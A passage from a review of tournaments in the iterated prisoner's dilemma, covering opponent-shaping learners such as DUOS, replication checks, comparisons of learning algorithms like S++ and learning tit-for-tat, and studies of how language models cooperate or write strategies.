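| Reciprocator | Exact strategy, payoffs, practice matches | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.82 | 2.53 |
| Naive learner | Exact strategy | 1.64 | – | 0.90 | 3.96 |
| COALA-PG | Moves | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.61 |

DUOS won although it outscored only two of its eight opponents, the naive learner and Reciprocator. Lee and colleagues compare this with TFT's record in Axelrod's tournaments. The comparison is only partly apt, because TFT can't outscore any opponent, while DUOS beat the naive learner by 3 points a round. Unlike DOWNING in 1980, the naive learner didn't decide who came first. DUOS still leads without the naive learner's matches, though its margin over LOLA-OM shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10.

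At the start of the series against the naive learner, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16 percent. To test whether DUOS's final strategy alone could cause this, Lee and colleagues replayed the series with that strategy fixed from the first match. This time the learner cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds by the end, and DUOS scored 1.37 points a round in the last match, compared with 4.39 in the original series. Unlike the Good Shepherd, DUOS had led the learner to cooperate by changing its own strategy along the way.

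Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93 percent of rounds, and in nearly all of them by the end. No two different entrants came that close to full cooperation. M-FOS, M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG scored between 1.04 and 1.42 against one another, not much above the 1 point for mutual defection. Lee and colleagues had trained these entrants against naive learners, and an agent that has only met opponents it can exploit apparently doesn't learn how to deal with an equal.

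How well M-FOS scores against itself depends heavily on training. The version entered in the tournament had the second-lowest score of the nine entrants in matches between copies, but two M-FOS agents trained with Lu and colleagues' gradual schedule averaged 2.99 points a round.

Access to the opponent's strategy helped somewhat. M-FOS, which had access, averaged 1.91 points, while M-FOS-H, which didn't, averaged 1.73. Most of that gap came from the matches against naive learners. But DUOS finished first without access, so shaping doesn't require seeing the opponent's strategy during play. DUOS did need thousands of training series against the right kind of opponent.

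TFT, a fixed rule from 1980, wasn't in the tournament, but Lee and colleagues tested it separately against the winner, DUOS. They also trained a new exploiter against the finished DUOS rule and compared the two scores. The exploiter could read DUOS's strategy before every match, yet it earned only 0.08 points a round more than TFT. The test compared only their scores against DUOS, so it doesn't show where TFT would have ranked against the other eight entrants.

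DUOS did less well in the other games, coming second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. It still had the best overall average of the four methods tested in all five games.

### Reproducing the earlier methods

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their versions of eight published methods against the original papers, in most cases using pass marks they had set beforehand. Two failed outright and didn't take part. LOQA, which steers its opponent's learning using estimates of the opponent's Q-values, reproduced its published result for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs.

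Four more failed at least one check:

| Method | What failed | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | IPD, narrowly (2.97 against a pass mark of 3.15) | Matching pennies |
| Reciprocator | The formula printed in the paper, in 8 of 8 runs | The released code, in 8 of 8 runs |
| COALA-PG | Training in a mixed population | Training against naive learners only |
| M-FOS | Self-play in the Coin Game, in 2 of 3 runs | Extortion of naive learners in the IPD |

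Of the eight methods tested, only LOLA and POLA passed every part of a careful check. Some of the failures may be weak evidence against the methods themselves. For example, Advantage Alignment has no released code for the IPD and its paper doesn't print the payoffs, so the researchers had to guess at both. But with six methods failing, a reader can't take published claims of cooperation or exploitation in this field at face value.

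The new runs reproduced the two results that matter most here. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04, compared with −1.06 in the original, and M-FOS extorted naive learners by almost the same margin as before. The evidence that M-FOS can exploit LOLA is weaker. In the tournament, M-FOS scored 1.66 against LOLA-OM's 1.53, so neither gained much and both mostly defected. This M-FOS agent had trained against naive learners and faced a different version of LOLA, so the result isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that an agent has to train against LOLA to exploit it.

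### Learning within a single match

All these learners update their strategies between matches or episodes. A network that remembers the whole match can also adapt between rounds without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained such networks in 100-round matches. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against random memory-one strategies, with no input identifying which kind it faced.

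The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies. They also learned to defect when the random strategies stayed but each network received its opponent's identity at the start. Cooperation here depended on the networks not knowing whom they had met, whereas LOLA cooperated less when it had to estimate its opponent's strategy.

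To explain this, the researchers separated the process into steps. A network trained only against random strategies learned to identify its opponent and play the best reply within the match. That made it a kind of naive learner, and a second network trained against it learned to extort it. When two of these extortionate networks then trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Two fixed extortioners fare worse, because they hold each other to mutual defection.

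Cooperation between extortionate networks was fragile under the more standard of the two training methods that Weis and colleagues used. Some pairs reached cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The networks trained on the full mixture from the start cooperated under both methods.

Early in that mixed training, the networks defected heavily once they had identified an opponent as a fixed strategy unlike TFT. The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, so cooperating with a fixed opponent scores better than defecting only if the opponent reciprocates about as strongly as Bob required of Ann. Few random strategies do, but TFT does, so networks of this kind have a reason to cooperate with TFT that they lack with most of the other fixed strategies in their training.

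## Comparisons of many learning algorithms at once

Besides the DUOS tournament, researchers have pitted more varied collections of ready-made algorithms against each other, usually in many different games rather than the IPD alone. The results depend heavily on which algorithms enter and how long the matches last. These comparisons also test whether reciprocity like TFT's helps in games where neither move clearly counts as cooperating.

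### Three comparisons with three winners

Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, entered nine algorithms in a round robin over 57 games, which are all the structurally distinct two-player, two-move games in which the players have different favourite outcomes. Fictitious play won. It assumes that the opponent chooses each move with a fixed probability, estimates those probabilities from past moves, and plays the best reply. A generalised TFT, which copies the opponent's last move in every game, beat only the random player.

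This is weak evidence against tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Defection dominates in that game, so fictitious play defects in every round, even against a copy of itself. It won because few of the other games resemble the prisoner's dilemma. When played once, 42 of the 57 games have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and only four of those 42 have another outcome that is better for both players.

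Copying also makes little sense when the moves don't stand for cooperation and defection. Suppose two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they start at different concerts and each then copies the other's last choice, they keep swapping concerts and never meet.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) compared learning algorithms on 600 games in which each player had up to ten moves to choose from. A basic Q-learner had the highest average score, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its lead over a gradient learner, which scored 0.710, wasn't significant, but it clearly outscored several algorithms designed for playing against other learners. The comparison didn't include TFT, and none of the algorithms tested, including the memoryless Q-learner, could punish defection.

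Zawadzki and colleagues then treated the choice of algorithm as a game, with the algorithms as moves and their average scores as payoffs. They resampled their data thousands of times to see which choices were stable. In 90 percent of the samples, Q-learning was a best reply to itself.

Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, tested twelve players on random games with three moves per player and got a different ranking. M-Qubed, a variant of Q-learning that remembers recent moves and can fall back on a safe strategy, came first. Fictitious play came fourth and Q-learning ninth. Bouzy and Métivier attribute the change mainly to their different set of players.

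| Comparison | Entrants | Games | Rounds per match | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airiau and colleagues | 9 | 57, two moves each | 1,000 | Fictitious play |
| Zawadzki and colleagues | 11 | 600, two to ten moves each | 100,000 | Q-learning |
| Bouzy and Métivier | 12 | Random, three moves each | 100,000 | M-Qubed |

Match length also affected the rankings. In one of Bouzy and Métivier's experiments, fictitious play was among the top three after the 100th round, but slower learners had overtaken it by the millionth. Weak entrants also affected the order at the top, as DOWNING had in 1980. UCB had the highest total after a million rounds. It plays the move with the highest score, calculated by adding the move's average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried moves. But when Bouzy and Métivier repeatedly removed the lowest scorer, along with all the points earned against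 it, M-Qubed came first.

### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 algorithms, including both learners and reciprocal strategies. The entrants included a generalised version of generous TFT, win-stay-lose-shift, evolved memory-one strategies, Q-learning and fictitious play. They played the 144 two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, one of which is the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

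They ranked the algorithms by six measures: average score, how often an algorithm scored best, its worst-case score, its success in a population where high scorers spread, and its results in two kinds of group tournament. They applied each measure at three match lengths, which gives 18 rankings. The table shows ranks by average score at each length, followed by the mean of all 18 ranks.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank |
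|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8.1 |
| Evolved memory-one strategy | 6 | 9 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generous TFT | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Random | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

S++ never ranked below second. Generous TFT started in the middle of the field and fell to 22nd in the longest matches, because it doesn't adapt to its opponent, whereas the learners have time to improve. Crandall and colleagues note that the TFT-like and memory-one strategies succeed in prisoner's dilemmas. Their low ranks come from the other games, so the table is evidence against TFT as a general-purpose strategy but not much evidence against it in the IPD.

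Bully's high rank shows how well a strategy that never learns can do against learners. Bully picks the move that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent responds in the opponent's own interest, and keeps playing it while the opponent adjusts. However, its rank on the worst-case measure fell from 7th in the shortest matches to 20th in the longest.

### How S++ chooses among experts

S++ doesn't learn a strategy move by move. It starts from the description of the game and computes a set of complete strategies, called experts. Some propose a fair division and punish departures from it, others try to bully the opponent, and one is a simple learning algorithm. S++ then chooses among them in four steps:

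1. It works out each expert's potential, the highest average payoff that the expert could hope to earn.
2. It rules out every expert whose potential is below its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently thinks achievable.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for m rounds. It tends to stay with an expert that meets the aspiration level and to try another if it doesn't.
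4. It moves the aspiration level α towards R, here the average payoff of those m rounds:

new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

The learning parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that S++ has an aspiration level of 3 points and λ is 0.99. After ten rounds of mutual defection at 1 point each, its aspiration level falls only to 2.81. S++ still excludes any expert that can earn at most 1 point, and keeps trying others that might establish cooperation. If none does, its aspiration level eventually falls far enough for it to accept an expert that earns less.

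This explains why S++ can do well against such different opponents. In Chicken, it first tries to bully a copy of itself, then switches to fair experts when that fails. Against Bully, it learns to give way. Against one of the simpler learners, it keeps up the pressure until the learner gives way. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, two copies of S++ soon start cooperating and rarely stop.

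Both the experts and the way of choosing among them contribute to S++'s high rank. With a simpler set of experts, its mean rank worsened from 1.2 to 6.1. An older version that doesn't rule out experts by their potential averaged 6.4, and Exp3, a standard method for choosing among experts, averaged 17.2. Jacob Crandall, who led the comparison, also designed S++, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But the margin is so large that the choice of measures can hardly explain it.

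S++ was less successful with people. It cooperated with them about as often as they cooperated with each other, which wasn't very often. Crandall and colleagues then added short messages, such as threats, praise and proposed plans, and called the result S#. TFT, by contrast, can communicate only through its moves. In the final experiment, on Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and S#.

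### Learners in a single game

Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, compared 14 agents in one game instead of many. Three followed fixed rules: TFT, always-cooperate and always-defect. The rest were learners of three kinds. Bandit algorithms track the payoffs from each move and ignore the history of play. Contextual bandits also use recent moves, but only to predict the next payoff. Reinforcement learners, including Q-learning, consider later payoffs as well.

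The fixed rules scored best as a class, followed by the reinforcement learners, the bandits and the contextual bandits. Among the learners, the contextual bandits cooperated most and the plain bandits least. Lin and colleagues conclude that a learner should either ignore the current situation or look beyond it to later ones. But matches lasted only 50 or 60 rounds, and the learners that used history distinguished 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five past rounds, so they had little chance to learn what to do after most of those sequences.

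Another problem is that the paper gives the payoffs as R = 5 and T = 3. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is then the better reply to a cooperator. It looks like a misprint, but the experiment may have used the printed values, since the bandits learned to cooperate with always-cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting would have scored higher. The success of the fixed rules is therefore weak evidence about TFT.

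### Selection among learning rules

A tournament compares learning rules once, but selection can also act on them repeatedly, with players abandoning rules that do badly. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated this for two rules. A selfish learner tries a slightly different memory-one strategy at each step and keeps it if its own score improves. A learner using the other rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), usually keeps changes that raise the players' total score when their scores are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their scores are far apart.

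In a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When just one of the two players used FMTL, nearly all pairs ended in mutual cooperation. If both start by always defecting, their scores are equal, so the FMTL player begins to cooperate occasionally, which raises their combined score. This puts its opponent ahead, and the FMTL player then favours strategies that reduce the gap, such as cooperating mainly after the opponent has cooperated. Once the FMTL player's cooperation depends strongly enough on its opponent's, the selfish learner gains by cooperating too.

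A learner that optimizes only for the players' combined score ends up cooperating unconditionally and gets exploited. One that optimizes only for equality gets equal but low scores, as two TFT players can.

Which rule spreads depends on how many learning steps players take before judging it. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins because FMTL's early cooperation lowers its payoff. Between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule can persist if it is common enough. After about 60, FMTL takes over even if very few players use it at first. Selfish learning can survive in some other games, chiefly those where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff but divide it unequally.

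McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against programs. In both versions, people would have earned most by cooperating throughout. Cooperation rose from about 31 percent to 85 percent against a strongly generous program, but ended at 33 percent against a strongly extortionate one. A simulated FMTL learner also did not cooperate fully with the extortioner, while a selfish learner did. This gives FMTL some protection against exploitation, but the evolutionary simulations included only two rules, and neither was designed to steer the other's learning.

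Selfish learners may be able to reach cooperation without a different learning rule if they change partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 gradient learners with Axelrod's payoffs. In fixed pairs, the learners averaged little more than 1 point a round. When they met a random partner at every learning step, their average first fell and then climbed to 3, which is full cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues also had Q-learners change partners, in groups of ten, but these mostly failed to cooperate. Group size may be part of the reason, since McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that small groups needn't reach the best outcome. The gradient learners could also calculate exactly how each change in strategy would affect their score, which Q-learners can't.

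### Learning tit-for-tat

People who deploy learning algorithms, much like Axelrod's entrants, must each pick an algorithm without controlling what the other side picks. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, call this a learning game. The moves are learning algorithms, and the payoffs are the average rewards those algorithms eventually earn. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither side could gain by deploying a different one. Two naive learners can each learn sensible strategies without being in a learning equilibrium, because one side might do better with an algorithm that exploits the other.

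Their proposal, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), applies TFT's principle to this game. Both sides first agree on a welfare function, which measures how good an outcome is for the two players together. In the experiments this was the sum of the players' rewards. L-TFT learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. If the other player fails to learn the cooperative policy, L-TFT counts that as defection.

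That is harder to detect than a single defection, since a cooperative learner also explores. L-TFT therefore fits two models to the other player's recent moves. One assumes a cooperative learner with an unknown exploration rate, and the other allows almost any behaviour. L-TFT resamples the moves many times and punishes if the cooperative model fits worse in at least a share q of the samples, so a higher q requires stronger evidence. Punishment lasts one episode of 20 rounds, and L-TFT announces it so that another L-TFT player doesn't mistake it for defection and retaliate.

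Clifton and Riché tested learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and in the Coin Game. Two L-TFT players learned to cooperate in both games. An exploiter that simulated L-TFT's test, and defected only when it expected to go unpunished, also ended up cooperating. Against a naive learner, L-TFT kept punishing, which left both players with low scores.

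Choosing q involves a trade-off. The table gives average points per round over the first 4,000 rounds of the IPD, with the row player's score first. The exploiter's strategy assumes an L-TFT opponent with q = 0.95.

| | L-TFT, q = 0.55 | L-TFT, q = 0.95 | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT, q = 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| L-TFT, q = 0.95 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

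Two cautious players do better together than two suspicious ones, which punish each other by mistake more often. But against a cautious player, the exploiter gets −0.98, while a second cautious player would get −1.11. In the equilibrium of the full game, one side therefore uses the exploiter 12 percent of the time, and the other uses the suspicious setting 12 percent of the time to deter it. The problem disappeared in longer matches, where every pairing eventually reached mutual cooperation.

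L-TFT also requires each player to know the other's rewards, which gives people a reason to misreport what they want. The test recognises only the kinds of cooperative learner that its designers thought of. In the Coin Game, for example, players can often reach a coin by several equally short paths, and Clifton and Riché had to adjust the test so that a harmless choice of path didn't look like defection.

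### When reciprocators disagree about fairness

The hardest requirement is the agreed welfare function. In the IPD with Axelrod's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives the highest total and an equal split, so almost any idea of fairness recommends it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games where different ideas of fairness lead to different outcomes. One is a version of the concert problem, with Ann's payoff first:

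| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach together gives the highest total payoff, 5. Going to Stravinsky together maximises the worse-off player's payoff, at 2. Tossing a coin between the two gives Ann 3 on average and Bob 1.5, which maximises the product of their average payoffs. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, so Ann and Bob can disagree without either being selfish.

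Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and an algorithm related to TFT that learns a cooperative policy for a given welfare function and punishes departures from it. Agents trained separately still cooperated in the IPD and the ordinary Coin Game. In the concert game and a modified Coin Game, they did slightly worse with partners that used the same welfare function and much worse with partners that used a different one. LOLA had no explicit welfare function, but its agents settled on different concerts in separate training runs, so agents from different runs often failed to choose the same concert.

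In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate. The modified Coin Game also produced mistaken punishment. There, the highest total payoff comes from always collecting a shared coin together, but this benefits one player more. Under an objective that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes take a separate coin as compensation. An agent that maximises the total payoff classifies this as defection and punishes it.

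If the punished player considers its own behaviour fair, it has reason to treat the punishment as an unprovoked defection and punish in return. Forgiveness ends such an exchange if it began with an accidental defection, because the accident is over. But if the players disagree about what is fair, the disputed behaviour resumes as soon as they make peace, and they can go on punishing each other without end unless one of them revises its view. The experiments show mistaken punishment that could start such a cycle, but they do not show a cycle that never ends.

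Different beliefs could have the same effect even if both players accept the same principle. Suppose that both want the highest total, but Bob thinks Bach is worth only 2.5 to Ann. By his estimate, Bach totals 3.5 and Stravinsky 4, so he insists on Stravinsky in good faith. Stastny and colleagues mention disagreements about beliefs but leave them to future work.

One remedy for disagreements about fairness is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. When the other player departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether that behaviour fits another function in its set. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the set instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no function, and in both games having even one flexible agent helped.

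However, flexibility can lower a player's score. If Ann accepts either concert and Bob accepts only Stravinsky, they will end up at Stravinsky, where Ann gets 2 instead of 4. Both still do better than if they never met, so Ann has a reason to be flexible, but Bob has a reason not to be. If Ann reasons as Bob does and accepts only Bach, they again fail to meet and get 0 points each.

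## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In most experiments that enter a language model in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament, the model reads the rules and the record so far and picks each move itself. Its parameters don't change, so it adapts only through the growing record in its prompt, a form of in-context learning. When a new match starts with an empty record, nothing carries over from the last one.

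Alternatively, the model can write a complete strategy, as text or code, which a program then plays. The model receives no information from the match, and its entry is a fixed rule like those in Axelrod's tournaments.

A language model starts with knowledge that other learners lack. It has very probably read that tit-for-tat retaliates, which a Q-learner has to find out by trial and error.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

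In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten-round matches in which the neutral letters F and J stood for the two moves. When one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 retaliated and never cooperated again.

Changing the order of the options, their labels or the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins) made no difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what this opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

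Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, which fairly describes its moves, but this opponent is a poor test of forgiveness. It cooperates from round 2 onwards whatever happens, so defecting against it earns the most. The same unforgiving play would lose points against suspicious TFT, which settles into mutual cooperation with any player that overlooks its opening defection.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three other early models against opponents that cooperated with a set probability. The models rarely defected first. Against opponents that seldom cooperated, the models retaliated often and were slow to return to cooperation.

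### Evolutionary tournaments with classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered TFT in seven tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies of each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player faced every other player under Axelrod's payoffs. The tournaments had five phases, and strategies that scored above average got more copies in the next phase. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so they lasted about ten, four or 1.3 rounds on average. The prompt stated this chance.

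The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the number of copies in the fifth phase.

| Models | Chance of ending | TFT | Google's model | OpenAI's model | Most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 3 | 2 | 2 | TFT (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
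| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | All equal |
| Newer | 75% | 0 | 16 | 0 | Google's model (16) |
| Newer, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 2 | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous TFT (4 each) |

TFT survived in five of the six tournaments and died out in the other. The Bayesian strategy did best overall. It estimates which strategy its opponent is most likely playing, out of TFT, grim trigger, always-cooperate and always-defect, then plays the best reply to it. The language models ranked between fourth and ninth on points per move.

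The payoffs explain TFT's extinction. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, so the continuation probability w was 0.25, far below the 2/3 at which steady cooperation becomes the best reply to TFT. Two cooperators earn an average of 4 points a match, while a player that always defects earns 5.33 against TFT. Only Gemini and suspicious TFT survived, and both open with defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase.

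The results at 25 percent are harder to interpret. Payne and Alloui-Cros see a point of balance there because the populations hardly changed. But they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score, then rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies had to beat the average by about 12 percent to gain a third. The scores may have been too close to change the rounded numbers. They also ran each tournament only once, so the winners at 10 percent could easily have been different.

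The next table shows how closely each model resembled TFT by giving its probability of cooperating after each outcome, in the memory-one notation. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o mini come from the newer models' 10 percent tournament. Those for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku come from the seventh tournament, where the three companies' models played each other, the Bayesian strategy and a random player.

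| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

None of the models played TFT. After defecting against a cooperator, TFT always returns to cooperation, but Gemini did so only one time in five, which puts it closer to grim trigger. Claude was far more forgiving than either rival, though some of that difference comes from the opponents it faced. GPT-4o mini, for example, forgave 16 percent of defections in the earlier tournament and 47 percent in the seventh. All three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of moves in the seventh tournament, which ended with six copies each of Gemini and the Bayesian strategy, five of Claude and three of GPT-4o mini.

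### Differences between companies and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. These matches lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the length.

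Across the ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are not fully comparable, because the nine most advanced models played only fixed strategies, once per setting, while the other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas also break the condition 2R > T + S. In one of them, T is 7, R is 3 and S is 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

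How a model responds to its opponent's last move depends less on whom it happened to meet:

| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Several of these models come much closer to TFT than the ones tested in 2025. Affonso classifies the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and likens them to grim trigger, because they almost never cooperate after a defection. But TFT never cooperates right after a defection either. It differs from grim trigger in that it resumes cooperation once the opponent does, and these figures don't show that case separately.

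The last round is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds, in more than half of ninth rounds and never in the tenth and last. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program exploited the known end of Axelrod's first tournament in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, although nobody could punish a defection there. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as a goal in itself. A simpler possibility is that it copied its opponent's ninth move as it had copied the earlier ones. TFT also cooperates in the last round with any opponent that has just cooperated.

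Newer versions from the same company often behaved differently. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but was 48 percent in GPT-5.4, a larger model. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 57 percent in version 3. Defections roughly double between GPT-4o mini and either GPT-5 Mini or GPT-5 Nano. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get 33 times as many defections, but the 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Affonso also calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, which fits Anthropic's models much better than OpenAI's, whose cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 54 percent.

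### Strategies that models write in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, following an experiment that Willis and colleagues ran with older models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and a model from the same company turned them into code. The strategies then played 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs.

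The results went into a Moran process with 12 players, starting with four of each type. Each player drew a new strategy of its type for every match. Each of the 500 simulations per setting ran until one type had taken over. Every model wrote strategies under three prompts. One described the game directly, another had the model criticise and revise its first answer, and the third disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

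Aggressive players took over in 2 to 27 percent of simulations, depending on the model and prompt. Without selection, they would take over in 33 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, but that count means little because cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperated with each other, and several of the contests between them were almost tied.

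Flipping 10 percent of moves at random raised the aggressive share in all 12 combinations, to between 14 and 40 percent. When eight of the 12 players also started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 percent of simulations. The aggressive share exceeded its starting two-thirds in three combinations (the paper reports two). Noise therefore harms the cooperative strategies that language models write, much as it harms tit-for-tat.

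A model's results in this design depend partly on how well it writes code. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) removed that problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini convert all the strategies of four Chinese models into code. With the direct prompt, aggressive players took over in 1 percent of simulations for Qwen3-Max, 2 percent for Kimi K2.5, 8 percent for GLM-5.1 and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5 percent, the same as for the four Western models in the earlier study. When DeepSeek converted a tenth of the strategies instead, these figures changed by at most four percentage points.

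Four of the six differences between the Chinese models were statistically significant, and Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that each laboratory sets its own level of cooperation. The tests are weaker evidence than they seem because they treat the 500 simulations as the sample, when each model supplied only one set of 75 strategies per prompt. Running more simulations measures that set more precisely but doesn't show how much a second set from the same model would differ.

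### Do the models recite tit-for-tat?

All these models were probably trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, so their cooperation might be recall rather than a response to the game. The easiest check is changing the labels of the moves. Akata and colleagues did this, and GPT-4's unforgiving play did not change. Affonso drew the labels at random from six pairs of letters and used four sets of payoffs. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the letters C and D, but a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

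The models' stated reasons are mixed evidence on whether reasoning drives their moves. In the 75 percent tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, but once when it cooperated, it explained that tit-for-tat had "proven to be highly effective". It also miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.3. The explanation looks like recitation, but Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning drove the move, because the miscalculation led to a different choice. In another case, GPT-4o mini cooperated after writing that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had just defected.

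Payne and Alloui-Cros add that models presumably trained on the same literature played in different styles. This is weaker evidence, since training can also affect which parts of that literature a model draws on. Gemini's response to match length is more persuasive. As the chance of the match ending rose from 10 to 25 and then 75 percent, its cooperation fell from 85 to 77 and then 2 percent. A model reciting TFT would have kept opening with cooperation, as GPT-4o mini did.

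The best test is to change the story, as Zúñiga Bolívar's third prompt does. The published payoffs also allow a more specific check. TFT never loses a match by more than 5 points, so if a model's cooperative strategies lose by more than that on average, they can't all be TFT. The table compares the direct prompt with the story prompt.

| Model | Aggressive takeovers, direct | Aggressive takeovers, story | Cooperative strategies' loss to aggressive ones, direct | The same loss, story |
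|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 3 | 410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 5 | 811 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 3 | 269 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 451 | 750 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 5 | 236 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 3 | 917 |
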